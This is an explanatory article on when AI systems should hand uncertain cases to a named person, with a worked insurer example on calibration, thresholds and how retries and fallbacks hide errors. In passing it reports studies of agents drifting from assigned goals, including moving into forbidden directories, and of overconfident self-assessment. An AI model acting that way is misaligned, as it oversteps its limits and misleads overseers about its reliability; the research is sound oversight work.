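# Escalating to a named person when an AI system is unsure, and how retries and fallback models can let it drift

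## What a system can do when it is unsure

An automated system escalates a case when it hands it to a person who has the authority to decide it. Escalation suits systems that are usually right, since they can decide the cases they can handle and pass on those where a mistake is likely. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys research, going back to papers by Chow and Hellman in 1970, on models that estimate how reliable each prediction is and abstain when the risk is too high, so that a human expert can take over.

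An unsure system can escalate to a person, retry or use a fallback. A retry runs the same system again on the same case or step. A fallback produces the result by another mechanism, such as a second model, an older rule or a default value. Both need far less time and money than asking a person, and both often work. Any problem lies in what happens to the system's errors when retries and fallbacks replace escalation.

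### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer has a claims system that pays or refuses each of 1,000 claims a day. A wrong decision costs 100 euros, and a staff review costs 10. The system gives each decision a confidence score from 0 to 1, its estimate of how likely the decision is to be right. The score is only useful if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches results, so nine in ten decisions with a score of 0.9 should be right. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, the documentation for a product that reads scanned forms, likewise explains that a reading with a score of 0.95 is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20.

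The insurer has set a threshold of 0.90, and the system may not act on its own decision when the score is lower. A review costs 10 euros and a mistake costs 100, so a review is worth the money once the chance of a mistake exceeds one in ten. On an ordinary day, 850 claims score above the threshold. The system decides these accepted cases without a person and gets 97% of them right. The other 150 score below the threshold, and the system would get 60% of them right if it decided them.

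| Score | Claims a day | Right if the system decides | Wrong decisions | Cost of those errors | Cost of reviewing every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 850 | 97% | 25.5 | 2,550 euros | 8,500 euros |
| Below 0.90 | 150 | 60% | 60 | 6,000 euros | 1,500 euros |

Without escalation, the insurer makes 85.5 wrong decisions a day and loses 8,550 euros. If staff review the 150 doubtful claims and make no mistakes, the daily cost falls to 4,050 euros, with 1,500 spent on reviews and 2,550 lost to errors among the accepted cases. Escalation is worth the money because the doubtful claims make up 15% of the total but contain about 70% of the errors. The 25.5 errors above the threshold remain because nobody reviews those cases.

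### One unreadable bill

In one of the 150 cases, a policyholder photographs a medical bill with a fold running through the line that names the treatment. The treatment could be physiotherapy, which the policy covers, or a wellness massage, which it does not. The system decides to refuse the claim, with a score of 0.62.

Hendrickx and colleagues would class this as ambiguity, meaning that the input does not determine the answer, for instance because part of it is missing, and more training data would not help. They distinguish this from novelty, where a case looks unlike anything in the training data, perhaps because a sensor is broken. Microsoft's form reader gives separate scores that reflect a similar distinction. If the score for reading the text is low, the system needs a better copy of the document, while a low score for the extracted fields is a reason to check whether the document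 is of the expected type. For the folded bill, the remedy is a new photograph or a call to the clinic.

**Escalation** means handing the claim to a named person who can make that call. This person must be on duty, competent, authorised and reachable, and must acknowledge the case. Until they answer, the claim is in a safe hold, the state in which a case or machine waits while doing the least harm. Here, the insurer neither pays nor refuses the claim, and tells the policyholder that it is on hold. Meanwhile, the insurer can settle the readable bills that came with the folded one. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of coding agents, lists finishing any remaining useful work among the right responses to a fault.

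The clerk rings the clinic, learns that the treatment was physiotherapy and pays. The record of the case now holds a name, a reason and the right answer, which can be compared with the system's wrong one. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a specification for work that people and AI agents share, describes such a record. The agent declares that it abstains and gives a category, such as insufficient evidence or a conflict between policies. A coordinating program then logs the abstention and opens a case for a person. A high rate of abstentions may point to missing tools or unclear policies. If the insurer's 150 escalations a day became 300, a manager could see that something had changed before anyone knew the cause.

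Whether a **retry** helps depends on the fault. If the connection drops and only half the photograph reaches the system, the fault is transient, meaning it clears when the system repeats the step. The fold is a persistent fault, which only outside help or new information can clear. Amazon's cloud software applies this distinction. According to its documentation, AWS's *Retries*, the software resends a request after a dropped connection or an overload, but never after a malformed request, because "sending the same request again cannot change the outcome".

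That reasoning needs amending for AI models, because many of them produce their answers partly by chance. The same photograph may lead to a refusal at 0.62 on one run and a payment at 0.93 on the next, without any new evidence.

A successful retry leaves little for operators to see, by design. Microsoft's *Retry pattern* recommends logging early failures as information and only the failure of the last attempt as an error, so that operators aren't flooded with alerts about problems that have already gone away. That is sensible for network connections, but for the folded bill it would mean a payment and a log entry that triggers no alert. Microsoft's *Best practices for transient fault handling* treats a regular or rising number of retries as the usual sign of a real problem and recommends an alert for it. Counting retries can therefore reveal a wider problem, but the individual bill would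 still go unnoticed. Microsoft also suggests a "dead-letter queue" for requests that have used up their retries. This is close to a safe hold, but it involves no named person unless someone has the job of emptying it.

Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* defines **fallback** as using "a different mechanism to achieve the same result". The insurer might send the photograph to a second model, apply an old rule that refuses any claim without a legible treatment, or fill in the most common treatment as a default. Each produces a finished decision to pay or refuse, and the record looks like any other unless the insurer also stores which mechanism produced it.

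Fallbacks can be hard to notice by design. Microsoft's design guidance *Fall back to other strategies* notes that users may not notice an automated fallback if it behaves much like the normal system. This helps a user in the middle of a task, but it becomes a silent fallback when nobody who could act on it hears about it. Under the old rule, only the policyholder learns anything about the folded bill, and all she learns is that the insurer has refused her claim.

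Escalation and fallback are harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest. To avoid a full review, CHAP also lets an agent put a quick question to a person, with a default that applies if no reply comes within a set time. But if the clerk is at lunch and the default is "refuse", the insurer has run a fallback, even if it labels the step an escalation.

### Three kinds of drift, and an error that never moved

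Drift is a change over time in a system's errors or conduct that nobody decided on. The word covers processes with quite different causes.

The world can change while the system stays the same. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines concept drift as a difference in p(X, y) between two points in time, where X is the inputs, y is the right answers, and p(X, y) is the probability of each combination of the two. The drift is "virtual" if only the inputs shift, changing p(X), as when a chain of clinics redesigns its bills. It is "real" if the right answer for a given input shifts, changing p(y|X). For example, the policy starts to cover wellness massage, but nobody updates the system, so it keeps refusing such claims with the same high scores as before. Detecting real drift typically requires labelled data, meaning cases whose right answer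 somebody has established. The insurer gets these largely from escalated claims, so it loses its main source of them if the system stops escalating.

Drift can also come from the system's own output. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "model feedback loop" for cases where a model's earlier predictions led to decisions that affect its training or validation data. Suppose the insurer retrains its system every quarter on past claims, including hundreds of folded bills that the old rule refused by default. No one reviewed those refusals, but they now count as correct answers. The retrained system may refuse folded bills with a score of 0.95, so they no longer reach a person. The new version will still pass if the insurer tests it on the same files.

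An agent, a system that carries out a long task in many steps, can drift within a single run without retraining. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, define goal drift as a tendency to deviate from the original objective over time. Their example is a coding agent that is allowed to change only certain files but gradually moves into forbidden directories. They tested four models as managers of a simulated share portfolio. Each model had a goal, such as cutting emissions, and then received news and emails that favoured a rival goal, such as profit. The drift score is the fall in the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. An agent that invests 80% this way in an undisturbed run and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. All four models drifted to some degree, although the best kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments)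 in the hardest setting.

Those models are now old. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that recent ones resist this kind of pressure well, but often drift when their context contains the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Fallbacks therefore call for care, because a strong model that resumes a task after a weaker substitute may inherit such a record. This evidence comes from a trading simulation, though, and may not apply to a claims desk.

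A constant error is none of these. The insurer's accepted cases included 25.5 wrong decisions a day from the start, and if nobody discovers them for a year, they will still include 25.5 a day. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports an experiment that produced both a constant error rate and a changing one. A small model solved school mathematics problems, and a second model, without the answer key, checked each solution and replaced those it rejected. When Rajput and colleagues left the small model unchanged, about 13% of the delivered answers were wrong in each round. When they retrained it each round on the corrections, the true error rate moved between 14% and 32%, while the checking model's estimate stayed near 3%. They ran the training only once, so the exact path means little, but the gap between 3% and even the lowest true figure is too wide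 to be due to chance.

Comparing this month's error figures with last month's can reveal drift if the figures are reliable, but it won't reveal an error that was there all along. Discovering a large error late also does not prove that it grew.

### The claim and the case against it

The claim under test is that retries and fallbacks can remove the signal that a case needed a person, which is a low score or a failed step. A retry can replace the low score with a higher one, and a fallback closes the case, so nobody finds it open. Engineers know about this effect and often want it. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* lists masking failures among the uses of retries. Masking does no harm if the failure was a dropped connection.

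Retrying is riskier when the failure is a wrong judgement. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then go through five rounds of checking. In each round, a fresh checker judged the current answer, and its verdict went into the next attempt. By the fifth round, between 75.9% and 98.5% of the cases that began with a wrong answer had received at least one approval of a wrong answer. This share is cumulative and cannot fall, so the high figures partly reflect the number of rounds. They still matter because a system that acts on the first approval would accept a wrong answer after a single mistaken one. Final accuracy fell for five of the six models, by 17.2 percentage points in the worst case.

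Many software faults clear without anyone's help, which is a reason not to escalate every one to a person. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, argued that faults in production software are often transient. In a passage reproduced in *Background on "fail fast"* (2024), he describes checking the error logs of several dozen systems for faults in the print spooler, where a second process retried whatever had made the first one stop. Of 132 software faults, only one persisted after the retry. Gray conceded that the chance of a fault being transient is hard to quantify, and a fault in a print queue usually matters less than one in a medical bill. Still, an organisation that called a person for all 132 faults would have made nearly all of those calls unnecessarily.

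Human review is also expensive. If the insurer had staff review all 1,000 claims, it would spend 10,000 euros a day, more than the 8,550 it would lose by reviewing none. Human review is slow, too. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) treats escalation as rationing scarce capacity, and warns that a rule that is best for each task on its own can overload the queue for everyone. Drift makes this worse because a system that starts making more errors has more cases to send to the same few people.

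The person may also be wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) describes an experiment on robots that can ask for help. The scripted stand-in for the human is deliberately reliable only 80% of the time, because a perfect one would have guaranteed a result in favour of asking. If the insurer's reviewers were right equally often, its 150 doubtful claims would still produce 30 errors a day. The errors and reviews together would cost 4,500 euros, against 6,000 if the system decided alone. The advantage disappears when reviewers are right only 70% of the time. At these prices, a review is worthwhile only if it adds more than ten percentage points of accuracy, which tired staff with a long queue may not manage.

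Letting the model choose between the three responses is risky. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) measured the accuracy at which different language models switch from escalating to acting, and found values from about 54% to above 91%. Going by that average, a model at the low end would decide the insurer's 150 doubtful claims by itself.

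## Getting a confidence score that can be trusted

The insurer's threshold of 0.90 makes sense only if the scores are calibrated. No model guarantees calibration by itself, so the insurer has to compare the scores with how often the model was right on settled claims whose correct answers are known.

### Checking scores against results

Suppose a supplier offers the insurer a new version of the claims system. The insurer runs it on 500 settled claims, sorts them into bands by confidence score, and compares the mean score in each band with the share of decisions that were correct.

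| Score | Claims | Mean score | Right decisions | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 200 | 0.95 | 164 | 82% | 13 points too high |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 200 | 0.80 | 146 | 73% | 7 points too high |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 100 | 0.60 | 61 | 61% | 1 point too low |

A mean score of 0.95 implies 10 wrong decisions among the top 200 claims, but the new version made 36. Those errors would cost 3,600 euros, while reviewing all 200 claims would cost 2,000. If the insurer kept its old threshold, the system would decide a group of claims that staff should review. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the margin of error for 200 claims is about plus or minus five points. For 20 claims it would be about 17 points, and the gap could be due to chance.

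Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses such a table into one number, the average gap, ignoring direction, with each band weighted by its share of the claims. Here it is 0.4 × 0.13 + 0.4 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.082. The result depends on where the tester draws the bands, which is one reason ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score in *ConfidenceBench*. The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the score and y is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong decision with a score of 0.95 adds 0.90 to the sum and one with a score of 0.60 adds 0.36, so confident mistakes count most.

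A well-calibrated score can still be useless. If a system is right 91% of the time and gives every claim a score of 0.91, its ECE is zero, but the insurer can't use the scores to choose which claims to escalate. The AUROC measures how well scores rank cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found good calibration with poor ranking in one small coding agent. After calibration, its scores based on token probabilities had an excellent ECE of 0.006 but an AUROC of 0.482, no better than chance.

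### Where a score comes from

A classifier picks from a fixed list of answers and assigns a probability to each, and the highest probability can serve as the confidence score. A language model instead assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes P(True), one way to get a score from these probabilities. The tester shows the model a question with the model's own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability of the token that stands for "true" as the score.

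Token probabilities depend partly on wording, so a model that is sure a claim should fail may look unsure because it divides its probability between "refuse", "reject" and "decline". Written reasoning makes a model look surer than it is. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the token probabilities for its final answer are badly skewed. Many commercial providers also withhold these probabilities.

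Asking the model how sure it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, is simpler and works with any model, but the reply is text and follows human habits such as rounding. In one of the tests by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61% from models that reason at length before answering. If an insurer's scores come in steps of 0.05, moving the threshold from 0.91 to 0.94 doesn't change which cases are escalated. Small models can be worse. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

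Agreement among repeated samples gives a confidence score without asking the system to rate itself. If the system reads the folded bill ten times and refuses the claim in six of the runs, the score for refusing is 0.6. For free text, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "refuse" and "reject" count as the same answer, and then measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. In a preliminary comparison on two language models, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) found that agreement had a lower ECE and detected mistakes better than either stated confidence or a measure based on token probabilities. But ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and a model that misreads the same smudged digit every time will still get a perfect agreement score. The insurer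 must also use all ten runs to measure doubt, because picking the most confident one would turn the method into a retry.

A second agent can judge the first one's work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked a fresh agent, built on the same model, how likely each solution was to work. The judges tended to accept solutions that looked plausible. One judge gave an 85% chance to a short fix to a library's search function, which turned out to fail. Another judge, told to look for bugs, noticed that later code would drop the new field and gave the same fix a 25% chance.

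Looking for bugs did not always improve the judgement, however. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for working solutions about as much as for broken ones, so the estimates were no better at telling the two apart. Asking several models does not reliably solve the problem either. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for predictions before any work began, all three agreed on the outcome of 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

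The remaining source of a confidence score is a predictor trained on past cases with known results. The insurer could train a small statistical model to estimate how likely a decision is to be right from the type of claim, the quality of the scan and the system's own score. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) applies the idea to whole agent runs, and notes that collecting such runs is slow and costly. Mammen and colleagues trained predictors on the internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output) of three open coding models. A predictor of this kind had the best AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task type. For the largest model on database queries, the best predictor reached 0.842, compared with 0.624 for calibrated token probabilities.

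That is the strongest result for any of these sources, but it comes from models of at most 14 billion parameters whose internals can be inspected. A company that rents a commercial model usually has to rely on what it can observe from outside. Any trained predictor is also limited by the past cases it was trained on, so it needs new cases when the claims or the model change.

### How well current models' scores match results

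Researchers have known since at least 2017 that neural networks can be overconfident, and measurements from 2026 show that language models still have this problem. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions in a preregistered study, meaning they fixed their analysis in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones may do better.

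ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of these asked for facts that a model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guesses at random among four answers and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105, but five of the 15 did worse than the guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest in the test. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so this is not a pure ranking of calibration. It is still a warning to anyone who assumes that a newer, cheaper model will keep its predecessor's score quality.

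Results are much worse on long, difficult tasks. Kaddour and colleagues used programming tasks that each required changes to about four files, and the three models solved between 22% and 35% of them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to estimate its chance on each. They removed 13 that were already solved or badly formulated, and the model settled nine of the remaining 87.

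| Study | Model | Task | Mean estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Average of 11 models | Six question sets | 88% | 79% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 100 programming tasks | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 programming tasks | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 programming tasks | 61% | 27% |
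| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 87 open conjectures | 62% | 10% |

The last row probably overstates the general problem, because a model that picks its own problems will tend to pick ones it underestimates. Its estimates were also somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 24% of the problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 7% of the rest. A mathematician could use these scores to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict success.

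Part of the difference between the rows comes from the hard-easy effect, a pattern psychologists also see in people, in which confidence falls too little as tasks get harder. To isolate it, Michael and colleagues had models guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. They could then check that chance against official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models gave an average chance of 34%, while the true chance was 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 81%, while the true chance was 92%.

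For the insurer, this suggests that scores may be about right, or even too low, on plain claims and too high on strange ones. A test file full of plain claims would then make the scores look more reliable than they are. *Act or Escalate?* likewise found that models' estimates of their own accuracy were miscalibrated, in ways that differed from model to model.

### Recalibration on labelled cases

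The insurer can correct a known bias without changing the model. Recalibration uses labelled cases to map raw scores to observed accuracy. The crudest version replaces every score in the top band of the insurer's table with 0.82. Platt scaling, a common refinement, fits a smooth S-shaped curve to the labelled cases, so each raw score gets its own corrected value.

When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the estimates of GPT-5.2-Codex, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, though a test on only 100 tasks may overstate the improvement. Platt scaling changes the scores but not the order of the cases. The AUROC for those estimates was 0.58, so even after correction they are of little use for predicting which solutions will fail.

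The same thing happens to the insurer's new version, whose three bands have scores of 0.82, 0.73 and 0.61 after the crude correction. None reaches 0.90, so the system would send all 500 claims to staff. The scores are now accurate, but the insurer needs a better way of telling good decisions from bad ones before it can automate anything with this version.

Recalibration also needs labels from both sides of the escalation threshold. Escalated claims supply labels every day, but all of them scored below it. To learn how accurate the system is above the threshold, the insurer also needs staff to check a random sample of the claims that were not escalated.

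### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers, and formally guarantees that the set will contain the right one at a rate fixed in advance. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most common version, which the insurer could apply to its current system as follows.

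1. Take n = 1,000 settled claims that played no part in training.
2. For each claim, compute s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the system gave to the right answer. A large s means that the system was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of misses, α, such as 0.025.
4. Sort the values of s from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here this is the 976th. Call its value q.
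5. For each new claim, put into the set every answer with a probability of at least 1 − q.

About 25 in every 1,000 of the insurer's claims are wrong decisions with a score above 0.90, so q is about 0.90, and the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.10. A claim with 0.95 for paying has only one answer in its set, so the system decides it. The folded bill, with 0.62 for refusing and 0.38 for paying, has both answers in its set, so it goes to a person. The threshold is the same as the insurer's old one, but it now comes with a guarantee that the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α, or 97.5%. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, because a bad model produces larger sets and more escalations.

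The guarantee is an average over all claims, so the error rate can be higher among the claims that the system decides alone. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so all 25 misses per 1,000 fall among those claims. If there are 850 of them, 2.9% of the system's decisions are wrong. If the system were unsure more often and gave a single answer for only 250 claims, the same 25 misses would mean that 10% of its decisions were wrong, and the guarantee would still hold.

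Conformal prediction also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examines eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. The models were trained on data from before February 2020, calibrated on data from February to July, and tested on data from after July. The target was 90% coverage, meaning that nine in ten prediction sets contain the right answer. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another. Standard tests for a change in the data detected one on all eight tasks, but could not distinguish the tasks with small drops in coverage from those with severe drops.

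The guarantee can fail even if the claims stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the settings of eight small language models. They varied the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its likeliest answers, and how much they compressed the model to save memory. On one set of difficult multiple-choice questions, coverage was 90.2% when the settings matched those used for calibration, but averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8% when they differed. Coverage fell less with other models and question sets, and some mismatches raised it, so an operator cannot predict the effect from the type of change.

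If an insurer's supplier compresses the model to save money, the insurer would therefore have to recalibrate its confidence scores, so it needs to know about the change. Switching to a fallback model is an even bigger change, so a fallback needs its own calibration.

Two partial remedies exist. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, which improved coverage on a standard set of exam questions. When the kind of change is unknown, another variant of conformal prediction adjusts itself as results come in. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this variant's guarantee is weaker, because it covers only the average over the whole stream of cases. An insurer could meet that average over a year and still fall far below it in a single month.

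### A score for the whole task

Suppose an agent handles each claim in 20 steps, such as reading the bill, finding the policy and checking earlier payments, and gives every step a score of 0.98, far above the threshold. If the scores are calibrated, the errors are independent and a single error spoils the result, the chance that the whole claim is handled correctly is 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, which is low enough that the claim should go to a person. To reach 0.90 for the whole claim, each step would need a score of about 0.995.

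Errors are rarely independent, and an agent may notice a mistake and repair it. If one misread name causes every later mistake in a run of 20 steps, each scored 0.98, the chance of a clean run could be as high as 0.98, and it cannot fall below 1 − 20 × 0.02, or 0.60. The step scores alone don't determine where in this range the true chance lies. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares three simple ways to turn them into one score: taking the last, the lowest or the average. In this example, all three give 0.98.

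A better approach is to calibrate confidence against the final result. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model to estimate at each step the chance that the whole task would succeed, and rewarded it for estimates close to the outcome. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From its first step, the trained agent could identify which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. If stronger models share this weakness, such a score is better suited to deciding which claims to escalate than to choosing which retry to believe.

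### Confidently wrong

Some wrong decisions get very high scores, and no workable threshold catches them. A forged bill in crisp print may score 0.99 because the whole image is clear. If the insurer raised its threshold to 0.995 to catch such claims, it would have to review nearly every other claim too.

Good calibration limits the number of confident errors but doesn't identify them. They are common where calibration is poor. In the programming tests by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of the estimates for tasks that failed were 0.7 or higher. A change in the data can make the problem worse. On the tasks with the largest losses in Lee's study, the models' predictions became more certain as they became less accurate. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) also derives a threshold from the costs of errors and help. He concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule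 for handing over, and that confident errors are what limit such systems.

### Triggers that need no score

Some reasons to escalate, such as an invoice the policyholder never sent, don't depend on how sure the system is. A retry may raise the score without resolving them. Ordinary program code can check for them before using the score, and send the claim to a person even if the score is 0.99.

A missing document is the simplest trigger. The insurer lists what each type of claim requires, and a program checks that every item is there. This stops the system from deciding a claim by guessing what the missing page would have shown. The check only confirms that each file exists, so the folded bill would pass. A stricter rule could require a legible treatment line, but if a model reads the bill, it may fill the gap with a plausible guess, and the rule would again depend on the model's judgement.

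For large sums, a fixed limit on the system's authority is more dependable than a score. The 0.90 threshold is based on a mistake costing 100 euros. If a wrong payment costs 20,000 euros, a 10-euro review is worthwhile once the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 2,000. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that, the insurer would need about 6,000 comparable claims without a single mistake. It is easier to bar the system from paying more than, say, 5,000 euros by itself. The insurer should apply this limit to the payment order, not the amount on the bill, because otherwise a large payment could pass the check if the model misreads the bill.

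A policyholder who asks for a person may know something that the documents don't show, such as that the clinic sent the wrong bill. A button on the claims page is a reliable trigger for review, but recognising the same request in a long email takes a model, which may miss it. If 20 policyholders press the button each day, the reviews cost 200 euros a day and can uncover errors that the system made with high confidence and no threshold would have caught. The reviews mainly find wrongly refused claims, because policyholders who were paid too much have no reason to ask for a person.

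## Setting the threshold and deciding who applies it

The insurer's threshold of 0.90 is one case of a general rule. If p is the chance that a decision is right and L is the cost of an error, acting on the decision costs (1 − p)L on average. A review at price r is cheaper whenever (1 − p)L is more than r, so the rule is:

escalate when p < 1 − r/L

At the insurer's prices, 1 − r/L is 0.90. The folded bill scored 0.62, so deciding it without a review would cost 38 euros on average, while a review costs 10 euros.

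Chow derived this rule in 1970, and researchers call declining to answer the "reject option". *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the chance of being right falls. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the system acts above 0.80, whether the true chance is 0.88 or 0.96. The insurer therefore needs accurate scores mainly around its own threshold of 0.90, and should collect many of its labelled cases there.

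*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the system knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. But small errors in the scores cost little. Suppose every score is 0.05 too high, so the system decides claims on which its true chance of being right is as low as 0.85. If 20 claims a day lie between 0.85 and 0.90, deciding them costs an average of 12.50 euros each, compared with 10 euros for escalating them, a loss of 50 euros a day. Doubling the bias to 0.10 quadruples the loss to 200 euros a day if 40 claims lie between 0.80 and 0.90.

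Confident errors do more damage because they can lie far from the threshold. In a simulation, Shaikh gave some wrong answers the same signals as right ones. As the share of such answers rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and escalations fell from 47% to 37% of cases. A manager therefore should not assume that fewer escalations mean the system has improved.

The 10 euros should cover more than the clerk's wages. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) lists interrupted work, delay and the effort of switching tasks among the costs of asking a person. If these added 5 euros to the cost of each review, the threshold would fall to 0.85.

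### Reviewers who make mistakes

Chow's rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If a reviewer is right with probability q, an escalated claim costs r + (1 − q)L, the price of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes. Comparing this with (1 − p)L gives a corrected rule:

escalate when p < q − r/L

If reviewers are right 95% of the time, an escalated claim costs 10 + 5 = 15 euros, and the threshold falls to 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85. Shaikh derives the same formula for an agent that has finished its work and must decide whether to hand it over, but his q is the accuracy of a stronger AI model rather than a person.

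Shaikh also assumes that q is the same for easy and hard cases, and he warns that this makes his results look better than they should. In his simulation, the weaker and stronger models together got 96.0% of answers right, compared with 90.1% for the stronger one alone, but he advises readers to ignore the size of that advantage. If the insurer's reviewers were right 99% of the time on readable bills but only 80% on ambiguous ones, the threshold for ambiguous bills would be 0.70, and the folded bill, at 0.62, would still go to a person. A clerk who can ring the clinic is likely to do much better than one who only sees the same photograph.

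The insurer keeps its threshold at 0.90 because it has not measured how accurate its reviewers are. If they are right 95% of the time, it spends 15 euros on each of the 20 claims between 0.85 and 0.90, when letting the system decide them would cost 12.50. That wastes 50 euros a day, but those reviews also supply labels near the threshold, where they are most useful.

In a long task, the best threshold can change as the work proceeds. If an agent has 20 steps left at 0.10 euros each, finishing costs another 2 euros, which raises the threshold by 0.02. But one more step may settle the doubt for much less than a review costs. In Shaikh's simulation, a rule that didn't account for the value of waiting handed over 68% of tasks, most of them at the first step, and got 93.4% right. A rule that did handed over 40% and got 96.0% right.

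### Fewer mistakes, more reviews

Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among accepted cases but sends more claims to staff. The table shows this trade-off for one possible spread of the insurer's scores, assuming the scores are calibrated and reviewers make no mistakes.

| Threshold | Accepted cases | Wrong decisions | Error rate of accepted cases | Reviews | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
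| None | 1,000 | 85.5 | 8.6% | 0 | 8,550 euros |
| 0.85 | 870 | 28 | 3.2% | 130 | 4,100 euros |
| 0.90 | 850 | 25.5 | 3.0% | 150 | 4,050 euros |
| 0.95 | 700 | 15 | 2.1% | 300 | 4,500 euros |
| 0.98 | 400 | 4.5 | 1.1% | 600 | 6,450 euros |

The first 130 reviews avoid roughly one mistake for every two claims reviewed. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 takes about 14 more reviews per mistake avoided, so the insurer would spend 143 euros to save 100. Raising it again to 0.98 takes about 29. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes the same diminishing returns in a physics problem and relates the slope of the curve to the threshold. At the insurer's best threshold, ten more reviews would avoid exactly one more mistake.

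The daily cost changes little between 0.85 and 0.90, so the insurer doesn't need exact prices. But it does need to know that a manager who insists on a threshold of 0.98 to reduce mistakes is treating each one as if it cost 500 euros, because 1 − 10/500 is 0.98. That may be reasonable if mistakes harm policyholders in ways the 100-euro figure leaves out.

There may also be too few staff to review every case that the best threshold sends them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes a variant that minimises cost while keeping the share of cases the classifier abstains on below a limit. If the insurer's staff could review only 100 claims a day, they should get the 100 with the lowest scores. The insurer would then have to put the other 50 doubtful claims in a safe hold, add staff, or accept the system's errors on them.

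### Thresholds that vary with the stakes

A mistake on a 25-euro prescription costs less than one on a 2,000-euro operation. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), Chow's rule has a separate rejection cost c(x) for each case x, so each case has its own threshold of 1 − c(x). For the insurer, c(x) is the price of the review divided by the cost of a mistake on that claim. If a wrong decision costs the full amount of the bill, a 10-euro review gives a threshold of 0.60 for the prescription and 0.995 for the operation. Claims of 10 euros or less never justify a review, because the review would cost at least as much as the mistake.

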